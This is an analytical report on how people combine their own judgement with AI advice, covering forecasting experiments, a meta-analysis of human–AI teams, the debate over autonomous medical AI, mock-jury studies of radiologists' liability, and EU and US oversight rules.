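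In ten rounds, participants had to type a code within a time limit to see the personal AI's advice. They obtained it 51 per cent of the time with a four-character code and 25 per cent with a ten-character one. Many tried the longer code and failed, so a low rate of use did not always mean a lack of interest. Twenty people never obtained the advice and three always did, so an average rate would poorly predict any one employee's behaviour.

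A company might try to offset the influence of a personal AI. In some rounds, the city's AI recommended a number equally far from the true outcome as the personal AI's, but on the opposite side. If the outcome was 500 and the personal AI recommended 560, the city's AI recommended 440, so that the two would average 500. Participants' final forecasts were off by an average of 24.9 with this adjustment and 30.3 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The adjustment could not remove the error entirely because participants also used their own forecasts and did not weight the two AIs equally.

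A real company could not make this adjustment exactly, because it would not know the outcome in advance or which employees had consulted another AI. An employee who had not done so would see only the misleading 440. In Liu and Sinchaisri's mathematical model, the unavoidable error is zero if nobody or everybody consults a personal AI, and at the weights they measured it would peak when about 58 per cent do. Employees who discovered that their company's software was deliberately giving them wrong numbers would also have good reason to stop following it.

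## Pooled results and the dispute over removing the human

In the inventory game, people who saw advice from both a formula and a language model did better than the language model with the same formula. On average, experiments that make this kind of comparison have found the opposite. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The tasks ranged from classifying images to writing code.

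To compare such different tasks, Vaccaro and colleagues used Hedges' *g*, an effect size equal to the gap between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary. If test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a gap of 5 points is an effect of 0.5. Many experiments tested several arrangements, so there were 370 effect sizes.

### Beating the person and beating both

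| Person with AI, compared with | Pooled effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of person and AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, where the person was stronger | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better of the two, where the AI was stronger | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

People usually did better with AI than without it, but worse than the stronger of the two would have done alone. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, a person with AI would score about six points higher than a person without it, and about two points lower than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

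The six-point gain may be easy to achieve. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that a person whose AI is more accurate can improve by following it every time, which raises the question of why the person is needed. The gain is still the relevant figure for a hospital that is not allowed to let AI act alone. It may be somewhat too high, because Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that journals favour studies in which AI helps people. They found no such signs for the comparison with the person or the AI alone, whichever is better.

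When people were more accurate than the AI, they did even better with its help. Choosing at random between their own answers and the AI's would have given an accuracy between the two, so they must have had some sense of when to listen to it. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust AI.

They cite experiments by Cabrera and colleagues with an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time on each of two tasks. People classified 81 per cent of bird photographs correctly on their own and 90 per cent with the AI, so they must have corrected at least 17 of every 27 AI errors. People asked to detect fake hotel reviews were right 55 per cent of the time on their own, little better than guessing. With the AI they reached 69 per cent, four points worse than the AI alone.

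The overall figure of −0.23 therefore depends heavily on which tasks researchers chose. It is roughly what one would expect if the AI was stronger in 70 per cent of the comparisons. Models have improved a great deal since June 2023, so if the same experiments were repeated now, more of them would probably fall in the group where the combination did worse. Results also varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor prediction for any one hospital or firm.

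In more than 95 per cent of the systems tested, the AI gave its input and a person made the final decision. Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average. Only three experiments divided the task between the person and the AI in advance. Their average effect was positive (+0.22), but the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87. The pooled result is therefore much better evidence about people who review an AI's answers than about people who work with AI in other ways.

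### Whether people had a chance to learn

People can learn when to trust a model only if they find out when it was wrong. In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy*, a reanalysis first released in December 2025 and revised in May 2026, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) checked how often the pooled studies gave people that chance. The typical study had one session with no practice and never told participants the right answers. The median number of cases was 30. Only 10 of the 74 papers included feedback on outcomes, though these supplied 98 of the 370 effect sizes.

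With feedback, the estimated effect of combining person and AI, compared with the better of the two alone, was +0.12. Without feedback, it was −0.17. Neither estimate was clearly different from zero, and the estimated probability that feedback was associated with better results was 84 per cent. When people saw explanations, the effect was +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it, and the probability rose to 97 per cent. When they saw no explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

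Explanations may help only after people have learned which kinds accompany wrong answers. Someone who sees a model cite a mole's irregular border 50 times, and finds out each time whether the mole was cancerous, can learn how often the model is right when it gives that reason. The lay people in the skin-image study saw 12 photographs, so they had little chance to learn this.

The evidence for this account is still limited. The estimate for explanations with feedback is based on 24 effect sizes, and none of the studies randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not. Studies with feedback may have differed in other ways, such as using tasks that were easier to learn. Berger and colleagues adjusted, one at a time, for the study characteristics that Vaccaro and colleagues had recorded, and the pattern remained. They also examined three studies with results for each case and found that participants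 moved towards a better AI over time when they had informative signals to learn from.

One-off experiments may therefore understate how well long-term users do. If a model is wrong 10 per cent of the time, a participant who judges 30 cases will see about three errors, too few to reveal a pattern. Someone who uses the model for 20 cases a day will see about 40 errors in a month of 20 working days, and may notice that most of them involve, say, elderly patients on several drugs.

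But this user also has to find out that the 40 answers were wrong, and clinics and lenders may wait months for an outcome or never get one. Physicians who received immediate feedback on 60 fictitious patients still did not learn that an AI's labels were useless. Long-term users may also lose skill or tire of false alarms, and a software update can outdate what they have learned about a model's weaknesses. Experiments lasting months, with and without feedback, would be needed to show which effects are larger.

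### The case for removing the doctor

In August 2026 the medical journal JAMA published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an opinion essay by Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla. They were answering a view they attribute to Robert Wachter, a professor of medicine, that doctors using AI will provide the best care and that care from AI alone will be medicine's "economy class".

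They claim that language models already match or outperform doctors at five tasks: gathering information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. They expect the gap to widen as models improve and doctors who rely on them lose skill. They also argue that when AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it is generally also better than people and AI together, so a doctor who supervises such an AI will tend to make care worse. They predict that AI will be ready to work autonomously in "some, maybe many" clinical workflows by 2030.

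Emanuel and colleagues rely on the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues for the general rule. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) notes that at least 20 of the meta-analysis's 106 experiments were in medicine. The essay also cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of doctors and AI did no better than AI alone, and the diagnosis trial in which GPT-4 alone outscored physicians who used it. It offers algorithm aversion as an explanation, and says that about three-quarters of studies on the subject have found it, most strongly among experts.

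Chess provides a precedent. A computer beat the world champion in 1997, and for some years after that the best players were people working with computers. Medical Economics reports that by 2017 computers alone had overtaken these teams.

The evidence that models outperform doctors comes from several comparisons:

| System | Cases | AI | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's AMIE, appropriate treatment | 159 simulated consultations | 90% | 37% |
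| ChatGPT o3, right diagnosis first | 377 complex cases (doctors: 302 of them) | 60% | 15.9% |
| Microsoft's diagnostic system, right diagnosis | 56 difficult cases | about four times the doctors' rate | – |

These are large differences, but the comparisons handicap the doctors. Those in the Microsoft study, for example, worked without colleagues, textbooks or the internet, and few doctors would try to diagnose a very difficult case that way. The essay also cites a randomised trial with real patients who had type 2 diabetes. Those who used a voice-based AI to adjust their insulin reached the best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care.

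According to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), Emanuel and colleagues dismiss a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. This is a reasonable objection when judging the models' own ability, since an old model's failure reveals little about a new one. But their evidence that doctors worsen AI's results is just as old. It comes largely from experiments published before July 2023 and a trial with GPT-4, and people might use today's models differently. Emanuel and colleagues make an exception for radiology, where they accept that AI alone has not reliably beaten doctors.

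Three of the four authors have commercial interests in the subject. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an online clinic that uses AI. His father, Vinod Khosla, has invested in Curai and was an early investor in OpenAI. The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI* adds that Emanuel is a venture partner at Oak HC/FT, an investment firm with healthcare holdings. It also criticises JAMA's press release for calling the essay, which contained no new research, a "peer-reviewed study".

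Vinay Prasad, a doctor who finds the essay's central claim plausible, replies that most people who write such essays in JAMA profit from what they recommend. These financial interests are a good reason to check the essay's choice of studies, but they don't affect whether the general rule is true.

### An emergency department in Boston

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) provide some of the best evidence for the models' ability in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, published in *Science* in April. They gave OpenAI's o1-preview the written records of 76 real patients from a Boston emergency department. Two experienced doctors diagnosed the same cases, and other doctors graded all the diagnoses without knowing their source.

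At triage, when a nurse has recorded little more than vital signs and a short history, the model gave the right diagnosis or a very close one in 67.1 per cent of cases (51 patients). The two doctors did so in 55.3 per cent (42 patients) and 50.0 per cent (38 patients). Epocrates reports that the model also matched or outperformed the doctors at later stages, but its lead was largest at triage.

Hindustan Times' *Will AI diagnose your next disease?* reports that doctors could not tell the model's lists of diagnoses from a colleague's. One doctor was right 15 per cent of the time and another 3 per cent. Guessing between two options would be right half the time, so these figures presumably include many cases in which the doctor declined to guess.

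The Boston records came from ordinary emergency care, which partly answers the complaint that models succeed only on tidy textbook cases. o1-preview was well behind the best models by the time the study appeared, so its score probably understates what AI can now do. But the study included only 76 patients and two doctors, so the exact size of the lead is uncertain.

The study tested a narrower task than practising emergency medicine. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, objected to a press release that described the task as making emergency room decisions. The model gave a second opinion on a diagnosis and did not have to decide in real time or manage a patient. It also worked only from text, so it had no information about signs a doctor would see at the bedside, such as grey skin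 or sweating, unless someone had typed them in.

The emergency comparison also did not include a doctor who could see the model's list. It shows that the model could outperform doctors at this task, but not whether a supervising doctor would have made its answers worse. Brodeur and colleagues call for trials with patients. In a passage quoted in allenlimd's *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, they also accept that existing tests may overstate how well models handle the messy data of ordinary clinics.

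### The American Medical Association's reply

The American Medical Association, which represents doctors and so has an interest in the outcome, adopted a policy at its 2026 annual meeting that AI should be an assistive tool and not an autonomous decision-maker. Its chief executive, John Whyte, objects that many of the studies in the JAMA essay are simulations and that not all support its thesis, according to TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina*.

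Whyte also points to research published in February 2026 in which most patients could not communicate effectively with language models. A model that diagnoses a well-written case may do much worse when a frightened patient has to describe the symptoms. The patients in AMIE's simulated consultations played roles written for the test, so they probably gave clearer answers than many real patients would.

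In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, Whyte makes a different objection, that performing a diagnostic test is not the same as practising medicine. This may be true, but it does not answer an essay about particular tasks. If AI reads an X-ray better without a doctor's corrections, the doctor's skill at comforting the patient is no reason to let the doctor correct the reading. Whyte seems to concede some of this in a remark quoted by The Medical Republic: "Zeke may be right about the tasks."

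Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*, gives a better reason for caution. Most of the studies measure steps in care, such as choosing a test or following a guideline, and improving these measures has often failed to make patients healthier. Ranji cites the Kenyan trial, where AI Consult improved clinicians' notes but did not significantly reduce treatment failures. The trial had no group treated by AI alone, so it can't test the essay's conclusion, but it does give reason to be wary of the kind of evidence the essay uses.

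Emanuel largely accepts the complaint about simulations. In *Ezekiel Emanuel*, an interview with Southwick (2026), he says that few of the studies took place in real clinics, and blames the absence of rules covering regulation, liability and payment for AI that acts alone. Hospitals will not let AI work without a doctor until trials show that it is safe, but they can hardly run those trials while a doctor must approve every decision. A hospital could start by running a model without showing doctors its output, then comparing the model's and the doctors' judgements with the eventual diagnosis. That would measure the model's accuracy on real patients, but not what would have happened if it had treated them.

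### When the argument holds

Emanuel's reasoning about very accurate models follows from the break-even rule. If a model is right 99.9 per cent of the time, a doctor who corrects half of its errors can wrongly override only about one right answer in 2,000 before accuracy falls below the model's own, and hardly anyone is that careful. There is also little reason to expect a doctor to find the errors if, like the savings-bank employees, the doctor has only the information the model has.

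A doctor's judgement can still be useful when a model is more accurate on average. Suppose two doctors are each right 80 per cent of the time on a yes-or-no question, a model is right 90 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. A majority vote of the three is right 92.8 per cent of the time, better than the model alone. Real doctors tend to find the same cases difficult, so the gain would usually be smaller, and a hospital would have to pay for two doctors' opinions.

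A study of more than 2,000 written cases found such a gain. UCSF CODEX's *Editor's Pick* explains that Zöller and colleagues combined doctors' diagnoses from an existing database with those of five language models. Groups of several doctors and several models gave the most accurate diagnoses. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* attributes this to doctors and models making different mistakes, since doctors often knew the right diagnosis when the AI failed.

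The doctors in that study never saw the models' answers, and a formula combined both sets of answers. This suggests that part of the problem in other experiments is giving one person the final word. A hospital could still collect the doctor's opinion without giving the doctor the final word.

The case for the general rule is weakest when the person knows something the model does not. In chess both players see the whole board, so a human partner has no private information to contribute. Written medical cases are similar. A reader commenting on Prasad's article argues that someone has already checked the facts in these cases, so the doctor has nothing to correct, whereas in a clinic the doctor may be the only one who notices that the record is wrong.

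Suppose a model is right about 950 of 1,000 patients. In 30 of the 50 errors, the record omits something the patient tells the doctor, such as having stopped a drug. If the doctor corrects 24 of those 30 errors and wrongly overrides 15 right answers, the doctor and model together are right about 959 patients. If the doctor wrongly overrides 40, the total falls to 934. Whether supervision helps therefore depends on how selectively doctors use their extra information to override the model. Better records, or a model that questions patients well, could remove much of the doctors' advantage.

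Average accuracy is also a poor guide when some errors matter far more than others. Vaccaro and colleagues say a person may be worth including, even if AI is more accurate, if the person prevents rare but very serious mistakes. Suppose AI alone makes 200 errors in 10,000 emergency patients, 10 of which are missed heart attacks. A supervising doctor catches six of the 10 but wrongly keeps 100 healthy people in hospital overnight. Total errors rise from 200 to 294, so the doctor would look like a hindrance in a study of accuracy, but most hospitals would want the doctor there.

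The same calculation can favour the AI. If the doctor caught only minor errors and sent two people with heart attacks home against the model's advice, supervision could be deadly even if it improved average performance. Studies would have to report which errors doctors remove and which they add, weighted by the harm each does. A hospital with that information might let doctors override the AI in only one direction, for instance to admit a patient it would send home but not the reverse.

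Some decisions have no agreed right answer, so accuracy cannot be calculated. NDTV's *Dr. ChatGPT Is Getting Remarkably Good At Diagnosing Health Problems* describes two 68-year-old men with the same slow-growing prostate cancer. Treatment may cause incontinence and affect their sex lives, and the men may reasonably disagree about whether it is worth the risk. An AI could ask about their preferences too, but a test that marks one option as correct cannot measure how well it does this.

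Hospitals also have options between having doctors supervise every answer and removing them altogether. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar, whose team studied 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI outperformed 78 per cent of them on one standard measure, but its advice did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average, because they gave it too little weight. Rajpurkar proposes that AI should read the cases in which it is confident and doctors should read the rest, seeing the AI's advice only when they are unsure.

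This would stop doctors from overriding the model where it is most likely to be right. As with the routed insurance claims, nobody would catch the model's confident mistakes, so a hospital would have to send doctors a random sample of the cases where the model was confident to find out how common those mistakes were.

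## Legal duties and how jurors judge disagreement with AI

A doctor who supervises a model has to consider what happens if an override is wrong. In the United States, an injured patient can sue for malpractice. A jury may then have to decide whether the doctor met the duty of care, which roughly means being as careful as a reasonable doctor would be. If the hospital's records contain the model's output, the jury may learn that the doctor saw a warning and dismissed it.

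### A missed brain bleed

Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues tested how much such a warning matters in an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in June 2025. According to 2 Minute Medicine, they recruited 1,334 US adults to act as jurors. In one written case, a radiologist missed bleeding in the brain on a CT scan, and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. In another, a radiologist missed lung cancer, and the patient died. Participants answered one yes-or-no question about whether the radiologist had met the duty of care, and the researchers counted "no" as siding with the patient.

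The researchers randomly varied what participants read about AI. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) gives most of the results for the brain bleed case.

| What participants read | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed the bleed, and its error rate | about 33% |
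| AI flagged the bleed | 72.9% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in each version, and the patient suffered the same harm. When the AI had correctly flagged the problem, about 17 more in every 100 participants sided against the radiologist than when AI was not mentioned. The radiologist got little or no protection when the AI had also missed the problem, because the difference between 50 per cent in that version and 56 per cent in the version without AI could be due to chance. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that in the lung-cancer case, 78.7 per cent sided with the patient when the AI had flagged the cancer, again more than when the AI had missed it too.

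Participants judged the radiologist less harshly when they knew how often the AI was wrong. The relevant error rate was the share of the AI's "normal" results that were wrong if it had missed the bleed, and the share of its warnings that were false if it had flagged the bleed. A radiologist who dismisses a warning looks much less careless when 90 of every 100 warnings are false.

Bernstein thinks people treat AI as "magic", and told AJMC (2026) that patients may have unrealistically high expectations of it. But participants, who couldn't tell from a written case how hard the bleed was to see, may also have reasoned sensibly that if the software found it, it was probably visible, and a careful radiologist might have been expected to find it too. Knowing the error rates would weaken both this inference and a belief in magic, so the experiment cannot show which one mattered.

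### Reading the scan twice

The same group then tested whether the radiologist's way of working made a difference, in *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* (*Nature Health*, March 2026). The 282 participants read about the missed brain bleed, which the AI had correctly flagged. In the version given to half of them, the radiologist read the scan once, with the AI's result already on display. In the other version, the radiologist read it first without the AI and then again with it. The radiologist found no bleed in either version.

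Participants sided with the patient in 106 of 142 cases (about 75 per cent) when the scan was read once and in 74 of 140 (53 per cent) when it was read twice. The second figure is close to the 56 per cent who did so in the earlier experiment when nobody mentioned AI, so reading the scan twice may remove most of the penalty for disagreeing with the AI.

The radiologist who read the scan twice also formed a view before seeing the AI's result, and either feature could have impressed participants. To separate the two, the researchers would need a version in which the radiologist sees the AI's result during both readings.

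A hospital could therefore have a legal reason to make doctors commit to an answer first, even if this does not improve their diagnoses. Answering first added about a minute per case in the trial by Everett and colleagues, and Bettelheim questions whether doctors can find the time for a double check. At a minute per scan, a radiologist with 100 scans to read would need more than an hour and a half extra.

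### Why deferring can be legally safer

Suppose software flags possible bleeds on 500 brain scans a year, and a radiologist who looks carefully would dismiss 400 of the flags. Two of those 400 patients have a bleed. Only those two dismissals can lead to a lawsuit, and the software's warning makes each one harder to defend. The radiologist gets no credit in court for the 398 correct dismissals.

The radiologist can avoid that risk by ordering another scan for all 400 patients, and loses little by doing so. Patients bear the anxiety and discomfort, and somebody else usually pays. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, makes this point in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. The incentive hardly depends on how good the software is. If only one of the 400 patients had a bleed, the extra scans would be half as useful medically but would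 still protect the radiologist.

Doctors call this defensive medicine, and Bernstein predicts more of it. Some of the extra testing could be worthwhile, since finding one bleed for every 200 scans may justify the scans if it prevents permanent brain damage. But fear of a lawsuit would encourage doctors to order scans whether or not they were justified.

Deferring to AI can also injure patients directly. In the brain-bleed case, the radiologist ruled out bleeding, and the patient then received t-PA, a drug that dissolves clots. The drug can save a stroke patient from disability, but it is dangerous if the brain is bleeding. If the software wrongly flags a bleed and the doctor defers to it, the patient may lose the benefit of the drug. Bernstein and colleagues did not ask participants to judge a doctor who had deferred to a false alarm.

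An earlier experiment did include doctors who followed AI advice and harmed the patient. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave each of 2,000 US adults one of four scenarios in which an AI system recommended a standard or nonstandard treatment, the physician accepted or rejected the recommendation, and the patient came to harm. Relias Media's *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests* reports that the decision was about the dose of a chemotherapy drug, and that participants tended to be more lenient if the dose was standard and if the physician had followed the AI.

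When the AI recommended the standard dose, a physician who accepted the advice had two factors in their favour, giving the standard dose and following the AI. A physician who rejected it had neither. When the AI recommended a nonstandard dose, the physician could have only one of the two, and rejecting the advice did not reduce their risk of liability.

This finding contradicts a common legal argument that doctors who follow unusual AI advice take on more risk than those who keep to standard care. It also shows that the pressure to defer is uneven, because jurors gave doctors a clear reason to follow conventional advice but no clear reason to prefer unusual advice to standard care. A doctor who rightly rejects an unusual recommendation may still lose some of the protection that standard care normally provides.

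There is less evidence that any of this changes what doctors do. The jury experiments measured jurors' opinions, and the increase in defensive testing is a prediction. Hospital logs show that clinicians still override many alerts. Fear of lawsuits may matter more in radiology, where a missed finding stays visible on the scan and a lawyer's expert can point to it years later.

### How far to trust a simulated trial

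A participant who reads a page and answers one question has much less information than a juror. At trial, lawyers for both sides question expert witnesses, who may disagree about whether a reasonable radiologist would have seen the bleed. The patient must also prove that the mistake caused the injury. Expert testimony might reduce the effect of an AI warning on the verdict, or a skilled lawyer might increase it by showing the jury the software's mark on the scan.

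Jurors also discuss the case, which could turn a modest difference in individual opinion into a much larger difference in verdicts. Suppose 12 jurors vote independently before discussing the case. If each has a 56 per cent chance of siding with the patient, at least seven will do so in about 56 per cent of juries. If each has a 73 per cent chance, that rises to about 92 per cent of juries. Juries often adopt the view of their first majority, so an experiment on individuals may understate the risk to the doctor.

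Most malpractice claims settle before they reach a jury, but lawyers base their settlement offers on what they expect a jury to decide. Penn State notes that settlements are usually private and that trials can take years, so the researchers used hypothetical cases. Bettelheim reports that there are few precedents on how AI changes a radiologist's liability.

The US experiments are a weaker guide to countries where court-appointed experts decide liability. An expert may know more than a juror about a model's error rate, but may also be quicker to treat the model's advice as accepted practice. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) reports a cross-national randomised trial that tested whether the pattern extends to these countries.

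### Who should take the blame

Researchers at Johns Hopkins argued in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2025 that "responsibility unduly shifts to the human operator" because doctors appear to control how they use AI (quoted in Bettelheim). They note that people consistently consider doctors more liable than AI vendors, regulators or the health systems that bought the software.

Doctors control the final decision, so it is reasonable to hold them responsible for some errors. But a hospital may decide how many alerts they see and how much time they have for each one, and the vendor knows more than they do about where the model fails. If a hospital sets a sepsis alert so that nine in ten warnings are false, it shares responsibility when a tired doctor ignores a correct one.

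A software company can defend itself by arguing that the doctor had the final say. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, describes a wrongful-death case in Alabama over a screening tool for heart abnormalities, in which the developer was not liable because its licence agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, says courts are now concluding that companies that design, train and deploy AI bear responsibility for what it does. These positions are compatible because a court can hold several parties responsible for different failures, but a doctor cannot know in advance how the court will divide the blame.

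In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for federal and state laws to protect physicians who use AI products as intended when those products injure patients. It wants hospitals, insurers and vendors to be responsible for harmful errors if they required doctors to use a particular product. It also wants AI companies to carry liability insurance and publish performance data. An AI system might misjudge a case's urgency without the doctor knowing, or recommend a treatment based on laboratory results that the doctor cannot tell are incomplete.

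According to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*, the policy would also protect physicians who choose not to use an AI tool or who decline its recommendation. A law that protected only doctors who followed the software would give them another reason to defer to it. Covering both choices would leave them freer to use their judgement, but if the law protected careless doctors too, it would remove one of their reasons to check the software's advice. The Association represents the physicians who would benefit, so legislators have reason to examine closely which conduct such a law would protect.

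The American Medical Association's own guidance does not exempt doctors from all responsibility. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) describes a framework that divides liability among physicians, developers and health systems. *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework* (Kallur) describes another AMA framework, for AI agents that perform clinical tasks, which assigns accountability according to each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. By that standard, a radiologist who had three minutes and no access to the model's error rate would be less accountable than one who had plenty of time and ignored a reliable warning.

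The demand for performance data could help doctors in court, since mock jurors were more lenient once they knew the AI's error rate. Ideally, a hospital would have its own figure for that rate, because the accuracy of some models varies widely between hospitals.

### What the rules ask of the reviewer

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and remain aware of automation bias.

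High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants or assesses a person's creditworthiness, and many AI-based medical devices. Systems that forecast a retailer's sales or set its clearance prices are generally not high-risk. The duties were due to apply to hiring and credit systems in August 2026 and to medical devices in August 2027, but amendments in 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

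Organisations that use high-risk systems also have duties, under Article 26. *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026), by the technology services company Cognizant, lists them. A hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. Those logs could help it find errors, but six months is often too short to learn whether a rejected cancer warning was correct.

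In the United States, the main federal rule concerns which software counts as a medical device. A 2016 law exempts decision support software that meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or certain other signals, it must work with medical information about a patient or about medicine in general, and it must support a health professional's decisions. The professional must also be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they are not intended to rely mainly on the software.

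The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. Previously, software that gave a single recommendation instead of several options would have had difficulty qualifying. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, including that the clinician can review the reasons for the recommendation.

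The radiology software in the jury experiments could not use this exemption because it analyses images. Cognizant points out that Epic's original sepsis model reached hospitals as decision support without FDA clearance. A doctor who saw a high score from that model might have recognised some of the inputs but could hardly have redone the calculation at the bedside.

KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* (2026) reports that California now requires health facilities to ensure that clinicians retain independent judgement when they use clinical AI. Eight US states passed laws in 2026 that limit insurers' ability to deny or reduce coverage based solely on AI. An insurer could comply with such a law by having an employee approve hundreds of denials an hour, unless the law also defines what the review must involve.

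### Whether people can do what the rules assume

The duty to be aware of automation bias is the easiest to meet and probably the least useful, because a reviewer can understand the bias and still miss a particular error. Many of the AI-trained physicians in the first Qazi trial seem to have done this.

Hudes, in *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?*, describes a 2026 test in which researchers gave 225 physicians written cases about critically ill patients with brain injuries or disease, along with AI advice. When the researchers steered the advice towards a harmful choice, physicians made a harmful decision 49.4 per cent of the time, compared with 2.0 per cent when the advice was sound. Only two of the 225 detected the manipulation.

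Physicians avoided the harmful choice in about half of the targeted decisions, even though almost none of them realised that anyone had tampered with the advice. Deliberately misleading advice is probably more persuasive than a model's ordinary mistakes, so the 49.4 per cent figure is a poor estimate of how often physicians would follow such mistakes.

Being able to review a recommendation independently helps more when the reviewer has separate evidence to check it against. The clinician at Penda who stopped a child's metronidazole had a stool test result, and the lung radiologists whom Lebovitz and colleagues observed had earlier scans. Written reasons alone are less dependable, as the skin-image study showed. The AMA wants standards for attributing and validating the evidence behind such tools. Henry (2026), in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*, adds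 that the information might include data sources and a grade for the strength of the evidence. A doctor who had ten minutes and a reason to doubt the advice could check a named clinical trial.

Neither Article 14 nor the US exemption sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. Hospitals could measure the share caught by planting errors in test cases, as researchers do, and counting how many their staff correct at normal working speed. The breast radiologists in the Lebovitz study had the training and authority to overrule their software, but too little time to examine most of its marks.
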